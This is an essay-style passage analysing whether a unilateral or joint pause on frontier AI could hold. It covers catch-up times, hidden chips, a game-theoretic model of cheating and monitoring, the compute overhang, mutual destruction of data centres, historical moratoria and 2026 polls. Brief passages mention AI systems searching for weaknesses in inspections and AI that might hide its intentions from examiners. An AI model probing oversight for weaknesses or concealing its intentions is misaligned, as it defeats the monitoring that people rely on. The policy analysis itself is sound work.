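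Actual leads have been short. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models in late 2025 were within 0.2 units of one another on their scale. With the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year, the tenth-best model was about four months behind the best. European companies trail by six to twelve months. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

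The Chinese lag is shorter than the formula implies. In mid-2025 the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China. If a Chinese developer had a fifth of the computing power it needed, it would take almost a year and a half to catch up at a factor of three a year. Catching up in six months would require *a* to be 25. Either methods improve much faster than the older estimates imply, or Chinese developers save a lot of work by learning from American models. This comparison can't show which explanation is right, because national totals are only a crude guide to what one company can spend on one model.

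A waiting developer can withhold its models and methods but cannot slow down other people's discoveries. These leads all belonged to companies that kept advancing and selling access while others followed. A developer that stopped and withdrew its models from the market would probably keep a lead of the same size for longer. But even if stopping doubled a six-month lead, the developer would have only a year, and Lifland and MIRI's team both expect alignment to take many years. A long wait is plausible only if the developer starts much further ahead than anyone has been so far, or if an agreement restrains the followers too.

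### Chips that nobody declares

The parties to an agreement would have to find the world's AI chips. Under Plan A, the United States and China would together track 98.5% of them in audited data centres, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). About 1.5% could stay hidden and supply a covert project to pass the ceiling.

The plan estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement, would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans clear evidence of a violation. The world total is so large that even this small share would be a lot of computing power. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

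Smuggling has already happened on nearly this scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached China through 2025 in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Export controls have no inspectors in Chinese data centres, so an agreement that both governments wanted to enforce should prevent more smuggling. But the estimate shows how much can occur even when one government is trying to stop it.

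A covert project in Plan A would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the agreement. With *f* at 1/30 and *a* at 3, the formula gives about three years for it to match those companies. Plan A expects a covert project to take much longer to become really dangerous. It puts the chance that one would surpass the top human experts, undetected, by 2040 at around 10%, even though that is 11 years after the agreement begins. That level is far above anything the companies had built when the agreement began. The project would also have few chips for experiments, and monitors would probably notice if it tried to use the legal AI systems for its research.

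The 10% figure is a best guess, and team members had different intuitions about it. It also covers only one decade. The plan assumes it will take roughly ten years before people can assemble computing power that nobody can track, so a developer that meant to wait thirty years could not apply the same figure to each decade.

Some critics think that counting chips misses the real danger. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement predicts that researchers will probably find and publish a learning method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Hidden chips would then be more than enough to build one. Plan A may make this worse, because it requires companies to publish their research so that outsiders can check it. In the scenario itself, researchers come close to an AI that keeps learning while it works, and everybody hears of it immediately. The AI Futures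 Project calls the idea "a huge gift" to any covert project.

The plan would let capability rise mainly through more chips, which inspectors can count, and hold back improvements in methods, which spread as soon as somebody describes them. Where methods did improve, it would steer companies towards gains that are hard to copy, such as huge sets of training exercises or techniques that work only at large scale. The plan also treats a sudden leap on little hardware as unlikely, since people have long tried to imitate the brain without success.

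Increasing the supply of chips creates an overhang that could be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. One contributor to the scenario would prefer instead to restrict chips severely and tolerate slower progress in methods. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The critics have some evidence that a far better method exists. Scher and colleagues note that people learn from much less data than current AI systems need, so it must be possible to learn more efficiently. This doesn't mean anyone will find the method soon, but the chance that someone does grows with the length of the wait. If it were 1% each year, it would be 26% over thirty years. A sole developer could reduce this risk by keeping its methods secret, but it would then lose the outside scrutiny that Plan A's openness is meant to provide.

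### Restricting the research itself

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would restrict research to deal with the problem. They admit that this is normally a bad idea but give three reasons for doing it. First, ordinary progress would keep reducing the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Second, progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing power required by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of improvement, and it did so with little warning. Third, a different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

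Their draft treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose systems more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips, better ways of making them, and ways of spreading training across many small sites, which would help people avoid inspection. An international body would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal.

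Technical knowledge and research have been restricted before. Under an American law of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen. The United States also treated cryptography as a military export until 1996. In 1975 biologists agreed among themselves not to perform certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Nuclear secrets are the closest precedent, but the people who knew them worked mostly for governments, while machine learning is already common knowledge in universities and private companies.

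To enforce the rules, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on related ones. They would track where these people worked and place auditors in organisations that might be hiding something. Governments could offer whistleblowers asylum and money, and would set penalties severe enough to deter violations.

Officials could watch a small group of researchers or a much larger one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. Intelligence agencies already watch groups of that size closely. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, around a million work for relevant hardware companies, and millions more know the basics. The few hundred critical staff are the most likely to make an ordinary advance, but anyone in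 the larger groups could find an unexpected method. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of researchers with common hardware might escape notice.

They also accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. That argument helps if the alternative is a race. A developer that had no rivals and could stay safe with less intrusive measures would have a weaker case for asking governments to watch scientists.

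If research went on unchecked, surveillance would have to target computers instead. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Those chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft prohibits training, which makes a secret run impractical. But if methods improved threefold each year, after three years the same capability would need a twenty-seventh of the computation, and 16 chips could finish it in 27 days. Inspectors would have to lower the limit repeatedly, until it covered the computers people have at home.

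## Whether partners in a joint pause would keep to it

If outsiders would catch up before a lone developer understood alignment, the developer can try to bring them into the pause. The sole developer is then a coalition, such as the United States and China under Plan A. But its members were rivals before the pause, and any member could become a rival again by secretly resuming development.

Gan's model gives an idea of what partners would lose by breaking a joint pause. In its scenario, a full-speed race between a leading country and one six months behind has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses alone for twelve months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer without being overtaken, while a joint pause can continue, and after 24 months it reduces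 the chance to 7%. (These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower instead completes its own development, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% after a 24-month joint pause.) A joint pause therefore helps mainly because it can last longer, but partners also find a longer pause harder to keep.

### Why a pause weakens with age

If both countries stop on the same day, the leader keeps the same lead because neither improves its AI. But both keep building data centres, and Gan assumes their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so either country could do research twice as fast after one year of waiting and four times as fast after two.

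If the follower secretly resumes on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If it first waits a year, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. After two years, it needs 5.7. The time falls by less than half each year because most of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, which extra chips do not speed up. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need 6.0 months at the start, 3.3 after a year and 1.7 after two.

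The leader has to notice the breach and restart its own development before the follower catches up. The time it has to do this, called the response window, shrinks even if both countries obey every rule, though an inspector who compared their best systems would see no change. An inspection system that took ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later.

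### A game between two governments

Gan uses a game to work out how long two governments would keep complying. The governments first decide whether to accept an agreement and pay for monitoring. Each then either pauses or secretly advances. If only one advances and the monitors find out in time, the other can restart, which returns both to the race they would have had without an agreement.

Each country values its survival at 1 and control over what follows at another 4. The two share control equally unless one gets away with a breach and takes all of it. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. Before paying for monitoring, a country therefore gets:

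- 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause;
- 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds;
- 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race;
- 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do better still by cheating successfully. Without monitoring, both cheat.

Suppose monitors discover a breach at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance that they miss it throughout a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). A cheat gets 3.2 if they miss it and 1.0 if they catch it, so cheating does not pay as long as

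3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

This requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. On the first day, when the window is 12 months, *m* must be at least about 0.032. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, or about 0.86 at that level.

A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will give up more than 1.5 to make it possible. The pause can therefore hold only if deterring a breach requires no greater sacrifice. With these numbers, the response window must be at least 27 × 0.383/1.5, or about 6.9 months.

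| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The limit falls at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter a breach, but both governments would rather race than pay them. The pause in the example is meant to last 36 months, and Plan A's five years.

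If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could be sustained until month 31.8. By then the scheduled restart is so close that a cheat could no longer catch up before it, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could not be sustained even on the first day. A slow response also shortens the agreement. If a government needs two months to restart its research, cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

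The countries could extend the pause by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting each other verify it. In Gan's scenario, the follower otherwise learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it matched the leader, the risk that remains with a 36-month joint pause would fall by about a third. Reducing the game's 10% risk by the same proportion makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, so a response window of 5.4 months is enough to support cooperation, which can then be sustained until month 25.5.

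Closely matched partners have less time. A follower with the leader's computing power needs 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short for any agreement to hold at the original monitoring cost. If the two countries start out equally capable, one that cheats is ahead at once, and cooperation depends on how long a lead it needs to dominate the other. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4 if the cheating country needs twelve months of full-speed progress, but not at all if it needs only six.

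None of these inputs was measured, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the dates are unreliable as forecasts. But the argument that the window shrinks requires only that chips accumulate and that a partner who cheats can use them.

The game also treats overtaking the frozen leader as a decisive victory, which may be too pessimistic. In the full scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader. But the leader still reaches the final level first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody left to copy. If all that mattered was who reached the final level first, the follower would have no reason to cheat.

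The game may be too optimistic in another respect. On the first day, the cheapest monitoring that deters a breach would catch only 32% of breaches in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as governments in the game do, but a government that cheated anyway, through miscalculation or panic, would succeed about two times in three. Monitoring that caught even half of breaches in time would cost 1.56, more than either side gains from the agreement.

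### What the partners believe about the danger

The temptation to cheat depends on how dangerous each government thinks it is to advance alone. Carlsmith's two-country example uses a risk of 50%, while Gan assumes 20%. If both governments put the risk at 34% and the other figures stayed the same, a successful breach would yield 0.66 × 5 − 0.8, or 2.5, no more than complying. They could then cooperate without any monitoring.

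But fear of racing also makes a breach harder to punish. The only punishment in the game is a return to the race, and a frightened government may prefer not to respond. When Gan sets the game's risks to those of the full scenario, in which racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race has become survivable enough that the leader would return to it. Cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

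The game covers a single round of decisions and leaves out false alarms and renegotiation. Partners who expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating, which should help them cooperate. False alarms would make cooperation harder, because a government might restart the race over a breach that never happened. Even with good monitoring, the governments could still end up racing, since a government that expects its partner to cheat is better off cheating too.

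### A faster race if the pause collapses

A pause could also end openly, with both countries racing again. The overhang of chips and methods that had built up unused during the pause would make the new race faster than the one they had avoided. Tom Davidson raises this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026).

Plan A holds back software improvements from about 2030 but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at an accelerating pace. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make this about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 (5²) times as fast as it would have been without the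 plan. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 (5⁴) times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

The larger figure depends on one estimate holding across a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power. If research sped up only with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, it would be 10 or 100 times faster, and a year of progress would take about five weeks or four days. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time, however many chips the researchers have. But even five weeks would leave governments very little time to repair an agreement.

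Unused methods would make a breakdown still faster. Under Plan A, governments decide which of the published methods are too dangerous to use, so a country that left the agreement could adopt all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion of their own. Davidson thinks this makes the pause less stable. If any of them could secretly build superintelligence within a week, each has a reason to act first.

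How much harm the overhang does depends on what would have happened without Plan A. As Davidson points out, if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't make matters much worse. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the plan could create a new danger.

The figures he uses also show that Gan may overestimate how fast the response window would shrink under Plan A. Gan assumes computing power grows fourfold a year throughout the pause. Under Plan A it grows about fivefold a year until 2033, but only by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034, so the window would shrink more slowly during the main pause, from 2035 to 2040. However, the countries would enter that pause with an enormous stock of chips.

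### Threatening to destroy the data centres

The plan addresses the overhang by letting each side destroy the other's chips. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that its writers also address the problem in their supplementary material. The United States would place nearly all its data centres within China's reach, and China would place its own within American reach. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. If one country broke the agreement, the other would destroy the cheat's data centres and presumably lose its own in return. The writers call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

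Carlsmith also suggests that partners might deliberately build approved data centres where others could attack them if cooperation broke down. He is more sceptical of relying on countries to sabotage one another's AI projects without a treaty, because this works only until one of them develops a good defence.

Davidson has three doubts about the threat. The first is whether inspectors would notice a breach quickly enough. If an intelligence explosion took only days, a delay of days could be fatal, and the partner breaking the pause might have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the inspections. He suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help look for such weaknesses.

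The second is whether the other side could destroy the chips before the cheat protected them or copied its most valuable work elsewhere. More partners would complicate this. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within Chinese reach if Europe cheated.

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking for fear of retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage the victim of a breach from destroying the cheat's data centres, because it would lose its own in return. To prevent the cheat from rebuilding quickly, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The immediate losses would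 be certain and enormous, while the danger from the breach might still be in dispute.

The exchange would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. Davidson calculates that in 2040 China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States. But the plan lets each country store its pre-agreement chips beyond the other's reach, and if only those chips were left, China would have a tenth as much. So if the United States cheated, China could stop the explosion only by accepting a worse position in the race that followed.

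Adding the threat of destruction to Gan's game shows why willingness to carry it out matters. Suppose destruction leaves both countries with 0, and a country caught cheating can expect it. Cheating is then less attractive than when the punishment is a race worth 1.0, so cooperation needs a response window of only 4.4 months and can be sustained until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. But the victim would also get 0 by carrying out the threat, compared with 1.0 for restarting the race and 0.6 for doing nothing. It won't carry out the threat unless it thinks those alternatives are much worse than the game assumes, and the cheat can work this out in advance.

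One remedy Davidson mentions is to hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would attack the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible but a false alarm much more dangerous. It would also require the partners to trust AI with an act of war during a pause they were keeping because they did not trust it enough.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, adds that a breach would be hard to recognise. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a research project was dangerous. A country could also use the threat of mutual destruction for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain by provoking mutual destruction, and American leaders would hesitate to sign an agreement that made this possible. The critique's main complaint is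 that Plan A has no rules for settling disagreements before they reach this point. When a Chinese company in the scenario comes close to building an AI that keeps learning while it works, American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain by phone until they agree.

One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. In the reply, the AI Futures Project invites anyone with a better procedure to propose it. It also argues that research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each case as it arose. This answers the charge that the plan is worse than nothing, but not the charge that its vagueness would deter governments from signing. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team also counts Davidson's criticism among the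 constructive ones.

### Freezing chips instead of methods

Davidson would begin the other way round, by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Fewer chips would accumulate, so AI would advance less explosively if the pause broke down, and any secret advance would be slower. A complete freeze would stop the response window in Gan's model from shrinking, because it shrinks only as computing power grows.

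Gaining capability through better software rather than more computing power has two main drawbacks. First, it is probably less safe. With plenty of chips, developers can run very large models that reason in words people can read. With few, they may have to use smaller models that reason in an internal code nobody can read, sometimes called neuralese. Davidson replies that people will have to align such models eventually, and could do so with help from the best models that are still easy to align. Second, better methods leak to covert projects, though developers could reduce this by choosing methods that run well only on their own specialised chips.

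A reader commenting on the Forethought essay adds that governments would have to argue about which ideas to allow, which is harder than counting chips.

Davidson is not sure which approach is safer. His main argument for starting with software is that governments could change their minds later. If better software proved too hard to align, they could build more data centres. If they built the data centres first and then found they couldn't reliably guard or destroy them, they would have to scrap some of the most valuable property in the world. This argument is strongest for a coalition whose members do not yet know how far they can trust one another.

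A contributor to the Plan A scenario prefers a version that restricts chips, and a reply in the AI Futures Project's discussion lists that version among about five plans competitive with Plan A. But freezing chips would make hidden ones more valuable. A secret data centre would have a small share of the world's computing power under Plan A, and a much larger share if everyone else had stopped building.

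### Approving the next step without giving it away

The partners may want to develop AI further while the agreement is still in force. Within a single country, the step-by-step approval that Carlsmith favours is fairly easy to arrange. A company's safety case may contain trade secrets, but the regulator doesn't build AI and can keep them from competitors.

Carlsmith sees no obvious equivalent between rival countries. Suppose the United States wants to train a more capable system and must first convince an international body, whose staff includes Chinese officials, that the system is safe. If judging its safety means understanding how it works, the Americans will expect everything they submit to reach the Chinese government. China could then use the American methods in a covert project, which would become dangerous sooner. Partners who examine each other's work closely enough to approve it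 therefore also learn things that would help them cheat.

Plan A avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish their research. Anyone can see nearly everything an AI researcher can see, although the trained models and customers' data stay protected. A METR staff member who had recently led a review of AI companies' risks explains on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, how much this would help. The reviewers had to justify in advance their need for each piece of information. The companies' lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. With full transparency, outsiders could find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about and check directly whether a company was following a rule.

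In exchange, companies would give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. According to Planned Obsolescence, governments would probably settle for a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors. Carlsmith also thinks national security officials, especially in the leading country, would find full sharing very hard to accept.

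Sharing would also make the partners more alike, which in Gan's game gives each less time to respond to a breach. Davidson raises a similar concern about Plan A, arguing that China would catch up almost entirely in chips and completely in methods, so it would be much better placed to win a race if the agreement failed. The AI Futures Project sees some advantage in a more even balance, because it wants to keep any single country or company from dominating. But the leading country would have to accept a weaker position in a future race for the agreement to work.

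Partners could share their research only with each other by stationing officials in each other's laboratories and publishing nothing. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion asks how this would stay stable if somebody found a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on a few hidden chips. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it without the other noticing. The pause would last only if each government feared misalignment enough to hold back even though the other might be proceeding. That would take a much stronger belief in the danger than signing the agreement did.

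Carlsmith considers other ways to avoid the secrecy problem. Everyone could stop without setting up a process for approving further steps, but the coalition would then have no agreed way to resume. AI systems might check a safety case and report only their verdict, or the countries might find evaluators neutral enough for both to trust, though he does not claim that either is available yet. Safety research is easier to handle than approval, because countries need not share all of it as long as each can show that its own next system is safe.

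A country powerful enough to impose the pause on its rivals could also approve its own steps without showing them anything. Carlsmith warns that this would concentrate power dangerously. Nobody outside that country could then hold it to the pause.

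## Whether publics and governments would tolerate a long wait

Unlike the two governments in Gan's game, which answer to nobody, real governments would have to justify a pause to the investors, patients and voters who lost out from it. Carlsmith and others doubt that they could do so for decades.

### Who pays for waiting

AI companies and their investors would be the first to lose from a long wait. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects its plan to cut the companies' profits dramatically in the short run, because it slows their progress and makes them publish their methods. Chipmakers might do better, since the project expects Nvidia to go on making large profits under Plan A, but a freeze on new chips like the one Davidson proposes would presumably end those profits. The AI companies are few, rich and already influential. A reader commenting on the reply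 expects them to obstruct the rules and spread doubt, and fears there is no time for the evidence of danger to become as undeniable as the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

Patients would lose any treatments that more capable systems might have found. Patients far outnumber investors but are harder to organise, because most people who would need those treatments are not yet ill. Firms outside the AI industry would lose a source of cheap skilled work.

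Countries with no frontier developer would share these losses without a say in the decision. Astral Codex Ten describes them under Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", which follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the permitted systems and a share of the wealth. A sole developer could offer the same terms, but a country that found them too ungenerous would have no other supplier.

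Waiting would immediately benefit some people, chiefly workers whose jobs a more capable system would have taken. But its main benefit, preventing a disaster, would be invisible. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the forbidden system would be catastrophic. Ten years without the system would look the same whether or not it was dangerous, so they would give the voter no reason to revise that estimate. Meanwhile, the losses from waiting would accumulate, and opponents of the pause could name people who had died of diseases that AI might have cured.

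The millennium bug caused a similar argument. Companies and governments spent heavily before 2000 to correct software that stored years as two digits. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, while others credited the repairs. There was some evidence for judging between these views, because countries that had done less also had little trouble. A worldwide pause would not allow such a comparison, because every country would have paused.

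Visible accidents can keep people aware of the danger, as the Hugging Face incident did in 2026. But a developer that waits competently will have fewer accidents, which will tend to weaken the support it needs to keep waiting.

### How earlier restraints ended

Governments and scientists have held back from dangerous work before, for periods between two years and several decades.

| What stopped | Who stopped it | How long | Why it ended |
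|---|---|---|---|
| Some experiments with recombinant DNA (genes spliced from different organisms) | Molecular biologists, voluntarily | 1974 to 1976 | The US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules that let most of the work proceed |
| Nuclear tests | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | November 1958 to September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing during the Berlin crisis, and the United States followed |
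| US funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses such as influenza more dangerous | The US government | October 2014 to December 2017 | The government set up a review process for proposed experiments |
| Pregnancies from gene-edited human embryos | Many governments, by law; in the United States, Congress through a condition in the annual budget | Since the 1990s in some countries and 2015 in the United States | It continues, despite a Chinese scientist's announcement of edited babies in 2018 |
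| Iranian uranium enrichment above agreed limits | Iran, in a deal with six powers | From January 2016; the United States left in May 2018 | A new American president withdrew, and Iran began breaking the limits in 2019 |
| Deployment of more than 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads by either side (New START) | The United States and Russia | February 2011 to February 2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired |

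The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research were short because people knew how to produce what they were waiting for. For recombinant DNA, biologists already had sealed cabinets, and by 1976 they had bred a strain of bacteria meant to be too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They also needed to agree on which experiments required which precautions. Gain-of-function research was waiting for a review process, which is easier still to set up. The recombinant DNA pause is the closest of the six to the argument for waiting, since the people doing the work stopped until they could do it safely. But a developer waiting for alignment needs a discovery, which it cannot schedule.

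Restraint on germline editing (changes to embryos that later generations would inherit) has lasted longest. Few people have much to gain from breaking it. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can often screen embryos instead of editing them, no army wants the technology, and a country that abstains doesn't fall behind one that proceeds. The ban is also popular because many people find germline editing repugnant. Advanced AI has enormous commercial and military value, so the temptation to break a pause would be much greater.

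New START, a treaty between rivals, lasted fifteen years. It required less of them than a full stop would have, because each kept enough weapons to destroy the other. Satellites and inspectors could count missiles and bombers, which do not get ten times cheaper every few years. The treaty is the best precedent for a high ceiling, under which both sides keep valuable systems and agree not to build more dangerous ones. But a war over something else wrecked it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two partly because of this record.

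The test moratorium and the Iran deal show how quickly politics can end a restraint. The Soviet Union resumed testing without having caught the other side in a major violation, and Iran was still keeping to the nuclear limits when the United States left the deal. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests in the autumn of 1961, including the largest explosion ever set off, and almost certainly prepared some of them before announcing that it would resume. A country that had secretly prepared to train a forbidden AI system could make up for lost time in the same way.

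New START and the germline bans required little sacrifice from their participants. Neither is a precedent for giving up something very profitable for decades while waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

### A pause that nobody ends

The opposite worry is that a pause might last too long. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions, with no fixed end date, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years.

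Barnett describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could tighten regulation until building it was legal but impractical. He compares this to American nuclear power, whose capacity has been roughly flat since 1990 partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. Or they could extend a pause that was meant to be short. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It became part of a policy of closing every reactor, and the last ones shut in 2023.

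These cases suggest that publics sometimes tolerate restraint even when it means giving up something valuable. Germans permanently gave up a large source of electricity. However, Germany had already legislated to phase out nuclear power a decade before Fukushima, so the moratorium revived a policy that had a large following. Germany could also buy electricity from elsewhere. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests is a weaker example. Barnett counts it among those that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. But the moratorium had collapsed by then, and the treaty restored only part of it, since it still allowed tests underground.

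Barnett expects governments to extend an AI pause by default because they could never be sure it was safe to end it. If an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination, nobody can strictly prove that a new system is harmless. He doubts that developers could meet such a standard within decades, or perhaps even centuries. The overhang would also make restarting more frightening each year, giving governments another reason to delay. People who wanted to keep the pause for other reasons, such as saving jobs, could also take over the cause.

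At the extreme, people who had lived with the pause for centuries might come to see technological stasis as natural, and humanity might never build advanced AI. Barnett does not find this particularly plausible, but he thinks it should trouble people who support a pause for the sake of the long-term future.

In the comments on the essay, one critic replies that researchers could keep working during a pause and regulators could allow specific systems once experts judged them safe, as governments banned nuclear tests but not laboratory research. Another reader accepts Barnett's timescale but thinks waiting decades would be worthwhile even for only a 20% chance of being 80% sure of safety. Barnett's argument is strongest against a rule that demands proof of safety. A developer that required strong evidence instead could resume sooner but would have to accept some risk.

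He also argues that a pause would be hard to maintain. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens because a country that offers low taxes attracts money from the rest, and a country that broke an AI pause might gain far more. The two halves of his case are consistent only if some very strong authority stops anyone from breaking the pause. A developer without rivals comes closer to that condition than anyone else. Having no competitors lets it wait, but also removes the pressure that would normally force it to stop waiting. The safeguards that help it keep its resolve, such as vetoes, unanimity rules and pauses that continue unless named people lift them, would add to the problem because they work just as well after the reason for waiting has gone.

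### What Americans say they want

In the autumn of 2026, American opinion favoured slower AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, conducted from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too quick, as did 54% of Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

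The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, published in October. In the poll, 57% called AI bad for society, and 33% saw a high risk that its growth would lead to human extinction. But 50% called AI good for them personally, while 49% called it bad. *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September CBS News poll, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

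These answers are only modest evidence that the public would tolerate a long wait. Respondents who say AI is moving too fast have not agreed to go without a medical treatment or to wait thirty years. Many also want a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with alignment. In the Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction.

A pause designed around alignment might disappoint workers who support one to protect their jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would still allow self-driving vehicles. Under Plan A, permitted systems could soon do most white-collar work. These workers might then turn against the pause, or insist on a much lower ceiling and want to keep it even after researchers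 had solved alignment. Barnett fears that a temporary pause could become permanent in this second way.

### What governments did in 2026

The American government was not close to adopting a wait of any kind. Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. In September 2026 Amodei published his call for an extra year or two. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed slower development, according to the Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'*. Speaking to a technology conference by telephone that month, Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

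Trump softened a little after his party's losses in the November midterm elections. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as telling the CBS programme *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Ten days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his country would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, or SI, his preferred term for AI in general. *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good".

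Trump's main argument against waiting is that China would get ahead, which would not apply to a country without rivals. But a government that thinks AI is almost completely good would still have a reason to go ahead, so removing the competition would not be enough to persuade it to wait.

On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. Beijing confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to SI and the Chinese one to AI.

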